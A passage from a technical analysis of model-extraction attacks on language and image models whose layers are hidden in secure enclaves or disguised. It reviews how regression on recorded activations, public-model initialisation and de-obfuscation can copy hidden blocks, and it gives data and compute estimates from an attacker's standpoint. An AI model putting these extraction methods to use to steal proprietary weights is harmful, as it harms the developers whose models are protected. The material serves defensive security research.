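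The slope of the error is then proportional to θ², so after t steps θ falls roughly as 1/t and the error as 1/t³. Reducing the error by a factor of a billion takes a thousand times as many steps. By contrast, once a student with a single unit is close to the solution, every step removes a fixed fraction of the error.

*Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration* (2020) reports the opposite result in experiments on another single-unit problem. Students with 3 or 10 units learned faster than a student with one, even when each width used its best step size. Most of the gain came from the early stage, when gradient descent makes little progress. An attacker can combine both advantages by searching with a wide student and then merging duplicate units before the final training, as Expand-and-Cluster does.

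### Large components first

A copy of a network can be useful before training has found every unit. For a ReLU network with perpendicular weight vectors and equal output weights, the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance in its output and the quadratic part for another 23%. A learner can fit both parts without finding any of the units.

The units can also differ in importance. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied one-pass gradient descent on targets with many perpendicular units and non-negative output weights aₚ. The nonlinearity is even and has an information exponent above 2, so the early search for each direction takes most of the time. The student learns each unit in a sudden transition, starting with the units that have large output weights. When there are many units with different output weights,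 these transitions add up to a smooth loss curve that follows a power law.

We can estimate the exponents from the analysis of one-pass training in the section on nonlinearities. Suppose that aₚ is proportional to p^(−β) with β > 1/2, and that unit p contributes aₚ² to the average square. A student that has learned the m largest units then has an error proportional to m^(−(2β−1)). At a fixed step size, the push towards unit p is proportional to aₚ, so the student finds the unit after about 1/aₚ steps, and the error after t steps falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β). But the step size must also be small enough that random errors don't outweigh the push towards the smallest unit the student is meant to learn. With the best step size for each accuracy, finding unit p takes about 1/aₚ² examples, so the error after n examples falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)).

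For β = 1, the ten largest units leave 5.8% of the target's average squared value unexplained, and the hundred largest leave 0.6%. The table shows how much each resource has to grow to reduce the error tenfold.

| β | Student units | Steps at a fixed step size | Examples at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
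| 1.5 | 3 times | 6 times | 32 times |

Moderate accuracy is therefore easy to reach only if a few units dominate, and high accuracy is hard to reach if the output weights fall slowly in size from the largest to the smallest. If 100 units have equal output weights, each accounts for 1% of the average squared output, and the error stays on a plateau until the student learns them all at about the same time.

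The explanation also fails for alternating networks, whose units are individually large but cancel each other's low-degree parts.

### Activations that fill few directions

In the theorems, difficulty depends on d, the number of input coordinates, but recorded activations may vary mainly along a few directions. Suppose the target's output changes by at most L times any change in its input. Then ignoring all but r directions causes an average squared error of at most L² times the variance in the ignored directions. When that variance is small, r can replace d in the bounds, at least approximately.

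A lower effective dimension can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. One-pass gradient descent needs about d³ examples to learn a single unit whose nonlinearity is the fourth Hermite polynomial. That is a billion examples for d = 1,000, but only 125,000 for 50 effective dimensions. *Eigenvalue Decay Implies Polynomial-Time Learnability for Neural Networks* (2017) makes a related connection between fast-falling eigenvalues and efficient learning.

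How much an attacker gains depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, with directions ordered from highest variance to lowest. In a block with 4,096 inputs, the first 100 directions account for 99.4% of the total variance if the variance of direction i is proportional to 1/i², but only 58% if it is proportional to 1/i.

An attacker can measure a particular block's effective dimension from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of its recorded activations, but the result depends on the method. One common measure, the participation ratio, divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. For the 1/i spectrum it gives 48, although 42% of the variance lies outside the first 100 directions.

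The attacker should also subtract the mean first. For independent ReLU units with Gaussian inputs, the mean accounts for 32% of the average squared activation, so without this step one direction appears to dominate even if the activations vary equally in every direction.

The architecture doesn't guarantee a low effective dimension. In the random networks that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, depth makes the representations of different inputs nearly perpendicular, so the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products become almost equal instead of decaying quickly. In trained networks with 32 layers, they also found that the average cosine between test images fell as accuracy improved. But a low average cosine doesn't rule out a low dimension. If the images formed ten equal clusters along ten perpendicular directions, the average cosine would be only 0.1.

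A copy that relies on few directions is accurate only on inputs similar to those it was fitted to. In the 1/i² example, the 100 directions cover nearly all the variance of the recorded activations, but only 2.4% of the variance of inputs that vary equally in every direction. An attacker who runs the stolen model on the same kind of text would lose little accuracy. But fine-tuning the layers before the block could move the activations into directions that the copy was not fitted to.

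The recorded inputs don't have to match the target's training data, as long as they vary in the directions that affect the target's output. Martinelli and colleagues recovered a 64-unit classifier of handwritten digits using only pictures of clothing as inputs. The recovered network had 11% more units than the target, and its weight vectors were about as accurate as those recovered using digits.

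## What regression on blocks of trained models has achieved

Researchers who compress or modify language models often fit a new network to a block with the same regression an attacker would use, then replace the block with it. These researchers can read the model's weights, but when the new network starts from random weights, the fitting step uses only data that an attacker could also record.

### Copying every feed-forward block

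The experiment closest to the shielded-block problem comes from *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), though its purpose was to make published models resource-intensive to fine-tune. They replaced every feed-forward block in several Qwen3 language models with a narrow network about 140 layers deep, which has about as many weights as the original block but needs far more memory during training. Each replacement started from random weights and learned from recorded activations.

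The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 28 such blocks. Each has 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and about 9.4 million weights, so about 9,200 token positions give as many equations as unknowns. In the main run, Sakamoto and colleagues trained each replacement on 2 billion positions, about 220,000 times as many. In a shorter test with 205 million positions, the squared error was 0.05% of the output's squared size at layers 2 and 14, and 0.6% at layer 27.

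These percentages make the copies look better than they are. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output, so a copy gets much of the output right just by passing the input through. When Sakamoto and colleagues removed the replacement's activation function, leaving its normalisation steps as the only nonlinear part, the errors were still only 0.07%, 0.15% and 1.3%.

The small errors added up when all 28 blocks were replaced. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so a perplexity of 15 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. On the kind of web text used for the regression, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 21.8. On Wikipedia articles it rose from 21.5 to 182, so the copies were much less accurate on text unlike the regression data. An attacker who copies a single block would avoid this buildup of errors across blocks.

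Sakamoto and colleagues then trained the 28 copies together to match the original model's next-token probabilities. Perplexity fell to 14.9 on web text and 23.4 on Wikipedia. Tripling the amount of this training lowered the Wikipedia perplexity to 21.5, matching the original model. An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities could do the same. Training only on the model's final outputs, without the regression, gave worse results at every computing budget they tried.

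The regressions for all 28 blocks took about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting the original model's own computation. A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish them in a little over two hours.

Larger Qwen3 models lost more accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After both training stages, the drop was 3.5 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters, 6.9 at 1.7 billion and 14.9 at 8 billion. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this partly to using the same amount of data at every size, and partly to the difference between their text and Qwen3's original training data. They also trained three models of their own and copied the blocks using the same text. For those models, perplexity on Wikipedia rose no more at 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, which suggests that width alone did not cause the larger losses in Qwen3.

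The shape of the replacement made little difference. For their own model with 1.7 billion parameters, Sakamoto and colleagues compared replacements with 1 to 142 layers and about the same number of weights. After both training stages, all of them had a perplexity on Wikipedia between 19.0 and 19.4, compared with 18.2 for the original. A plain network with one hidden layer of 9,216 units did best, even though the original blocks have gated units, so an attacker may not need to know the block's exact form. But very deep replacements did need skip connections. In the test on Qwen3-0.6B, a 141-layer network without them had errors of 45% to almost 100%.

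Sakamoto and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, fitting ordinary feed-forward blocks to the deep networks. This took about the same resources as the original conversion, or about 50 times as much as one fine-tuning run, and it was less efficient with text from other sources. The deep networks had 141 hidden layers, but they had been trained to imitate shallow blocks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to copy deep networks in general.

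### Replacing several layers with one small network

A full transformer layer contains a feed-forward block and an attention block, which combines information from different token positions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, replaced a run of consecutive layers in Llama2-7B with one small network, which reduced the model's size by about a quarter. The small network started from random weights and learned from 30,000 text samples to map the activations entering the first removed layer to those leaving the last.

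The compressed model kept 93% of the original's average accuracy on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Simply deleting a similar number of layers still kept 89%, because Chen, Hu and colleagues had chosen the layers that change their input least. They also measured how often the answers matched the original's, giving more weight to questions on which the original was confident. This score was 84% with the small network and 73% without it.

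The small network did not help with harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 16.5%. It scored 2.2% when the small network replaced some of its layers and 2.0% when those layers were deleted without a replacement. The small network had far fewer weights than the layers it replaced, so it may have been too small. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that more training gradually restores performance on mathematics.

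They also tested whether the starting weights matter. When the replacement was a full transformer layer, starting from random weights gave 45.1% average accuracy and 81.2% agreement with the original model's answers. Starting from a copy of the first removed layer gave 45.2% and 82.7%. Halving the width of the small feed-forward network lowered agreement from 83.7% to 80.7% but didn't reduce accuracy. Performance fell roughly linearly as they increased the share of the model's parameters removed from 2% to 25%.

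More recent studies still use this method as a baseline. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-4B, spending 80% of the training budget on regression and 20% on next-token prediction. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026) also compares against ReplaceMe, which replaces several layers with a single linear map. If a linear map is a reasonable replacement, the removed layers were probably doing little that is hard to learn, so these results may not carry over to the layers a developer would choose to hide.

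In the largest experiment, *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at NVIDIA made smaller versions of the blocks in Llama-3.1-70B, with feed-forward widths between 10% and 87% of the original. They initialised these blocks with the most important parts of the original weights, then trained each one separately on about a billion tokens to match the original block's outputs. After choosing one version for each layer, they trained the assembled model as a whole. With at most 45 billion tokens of training in total, it kept 98.4% of the original model's benchmark accuracy. An attacker who can't read the weights couldn't initialise blocks this way, so the result mainly shows that separately trained blocks can work together in a very large model.

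### Why hiding the first layers defeated the attack

Attacks on partly hidden language models have had more mixed results. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) hid a few layers of models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. Their simulated attacker knew the architecture of the hidden layers, replaced them with randomly initialised ones and trained the resulting model on 51,000 examples. The table gives the copy's scores as a percentage of the original's, averaged over 16 benchmarks.

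| Hidden part of Llama2-70B | Hidden layers trained on their own recorded outputs | Hidden layers trained on the whole model's outputs | All layers trained on the whole model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| First two layers | 22.4% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| All 80 layers | 22.8% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

Hiding the first two layers worked as well as hiding the whole model. The remaining 22% comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns some points. The copy scored almost zero on open-ended tasks.

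The hidden layer's position mattered in the other models too, but not always in the same way. In Llama2-7B, hiding any one of roughly the first 14 layers kept the copy's score near 20%, while hiding a later layer gave less protection. In Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, only the first two layers gave strong protection. In the much smaller OPT-350M, the middle layers protected best.

Huang and colleagues support their design with a theorem about an infinitely deep network made only of attention layers. If the copy of a sufficiently early layer has randomly drawn weights, the later layers almost surely turn all token representations into multiples of a single vector, which destroys the information in the text. However, the output of a network with finitely many layers changes continuously with its weights, so a sufficiently accurate copy would still work. The theorem describes how errors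 spread and doesn't show that early layers are hard to learn.

Several other results suggest that a stronger attack might have succeeded. In the short test by Sakamoto and colleagues, the copy of layer 2 had a much smaller relative error than the copy of layer 27. Their regression covered only feed-forward blocks, whereas Huang and colleagues' attacker also had to learn attention, but the regression used far more data. If the attacker's 51,000 examples averaged 100 tokens each, they contained about 5 million positions, roughly 1/400 of the number Sakamoto and colleagues used for each block.

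Huang and colleagues also varied how much of Llama2-7B's first layer they hid. The copy scored up to 85% when they hid only a small part, starting with a single attention matrix, and 22% when they hid the entire layer. The attacker trained on the whole model's outputs. An attacker with access to the inputs and outputs of the single attention matrix could have recovered it exactly from about 4,100 recorded positions.

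The attack may also have changed the random weights too little. Huang and colleagues measured the model's loss with random weights in the hidden layers, before any training. For Llama2-7B, the correlation between this loss and the copy's average score after training was −0.98. We would expect such a strong correlation if training had repaired little of the damage done by the random weights.

Increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the copy's score only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer of Llama2-7B was hidden, but from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden. The copy was also trained on the whole model's outputs, so the comparison doesn't show how more data would affect regression on the hidden layer's own outputs.

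*Taylor Unswift* (2024) reports a similar failure. The attacker replaced the feed-forward weights of Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained them to match the whole model's outputs. The retrained model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. An attacker who can record activations at each block has much more information.

### How the data compares with the equation count

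All of the block-copying experiments seem to have used more data than the equation count requires. The table compares the two for four targets.

| Target | Weights | Positions needed by the count | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block of Qwen3-0.6B | 9.4 million | 9,200 | 2 billion positions |
| One feed-forward block of Llama-3.1-70B | 705 million | 86,000 | about 1 billion positions |
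| About a quarter of Llama2-7B | 1.7 billion | 410,000 | 30,000 text samples |
| First layer of Llama2-7B | 202 million | 49,000 | 51,000 to 500,000 examples |

For the third row, the samples need to average only 14 tokens to reach the count, and ordinary text samples are much longer. None of these experiments tested how little data would suffice, so the large ratios don't show that that much data was necessary. The count also assumes that the learner is looking for a network with exactly the target's form. Most of the replacements had a different form or fewer units, so some error could remain even with unlimited data.

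### Starting from a public model

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning a public one. An attacker can then fill the hidden layers with the public model's weights, which may be close to the secret ones. The theorems on learning from examples don't cover this case, because they assume the learner knows nothing about the target's particular weights.

Zhang and colleagues studied such an attacker in their 2023 comparison of shielding schemes for image classifiers. The attacker started with a public model, copied in every exposed layer of the target, and then fine-tuned the result on labels predicted by the target. The fine-tuning used fewer than 1% as many images as the target's training set. The table shows the stolen copy's accuracy for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on a 100-class task.

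| Part hidden from the attacker | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| A random fifth of the layers | 79.3% |
| The first four layers | 78.0% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% |
| The last layer | 70.1% |
| The whole model | 15.4% |

This attack needed far less data than the equation count suggests. The last layer has about 51,000 weights, but the attacker had labels for fewer than 500 of the 50,000 training images. Those labels contain at most about 3,300 bits of information, which is far too little to determine the weights but was enough to train a useful classifier on top of the exposed layers.

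When the whole target was hidden, the attacker still started from the public model, but the copy reached only 15.4%. The copy did better when some layers were exposed, because fine-tuning had already adapted those layers to the task.

Hiding the first layers gave less protection here than hiding the last one, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. This is likely because the attacker here could start from public versions of the early layers, while Huang and colleagues' attacker had to start the hidden layers from random weights. Early layers of image classifiers tend to detect general features such as edges, so the public versions are good substitutes. The two studies also used very different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

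Hiding more layers eventually stopped the attack, but the amount needed varied. Zhang and colleagues hid layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, starting from the output. To make the attack no more effective than it was against a fully hidden model, they had to hide all of the computation on two datasets but only 39% on two others. Their design, TEESlice, avoids this problem by leaving the public model unchanged and training small private additions that stay inside the enclave. With TEESlice, stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully hidden model, across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 times for the earlier schemes.

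Knowing the public model that a private model was fine-tuned from also helps an attacker against schemes that disguise the weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, studied designs that run the nonlinear steps in the enclave and send disguised weight matrices to the graphics processor. The disguises reorder or rescale the columns of a matrix, or add a simple mask to it. Because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the attacker can match the disguised columns with those of the public model and undo much of the disguise. The attacker can then train an accurate copy using task data equal to at most 1% of the original training set.

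Zhou and colleagues also proposed disguises that mix rows and columns, which on average reduced the attack's success to the level expected against a fully hidden model. They tested these disguises only against their original attack, without adapting it. Because the attack relies on seeing the disguised weights, it does not show how hard it is to learn a fully hidden block from its inputs and outputs.

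### Missing experiments

None of these studies fitted the same real block with increasing amounts of data, starting below the equation count. Such a test could show whether the error drops sharply near the count or falls slowly over many multiples of it. None of them hid many consecutive layers and then trained a randomly initialised copy of the same size on billions of recorded positions, either. This experiment would be especially useful to a developer because the theory gives stronger reasons to expect difficulty from depth than from anything else.

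None of the studies built a block to resemble the hard families. One could train the same replacement network on the same recorded inputs, once with the outputs of an ordinary block and once with those of an alternating network or a triangle wave. The closest comparison is a small test in which Sakamoto and colleagues copied a gated block with 128 inputs and random weights. Their chosen design had a relative error of about 35%, compared with 0.05% for the trained block at layer 2 of Qwen3-0.6B. The two tests differed in block size and inputs as well as weights, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to training.
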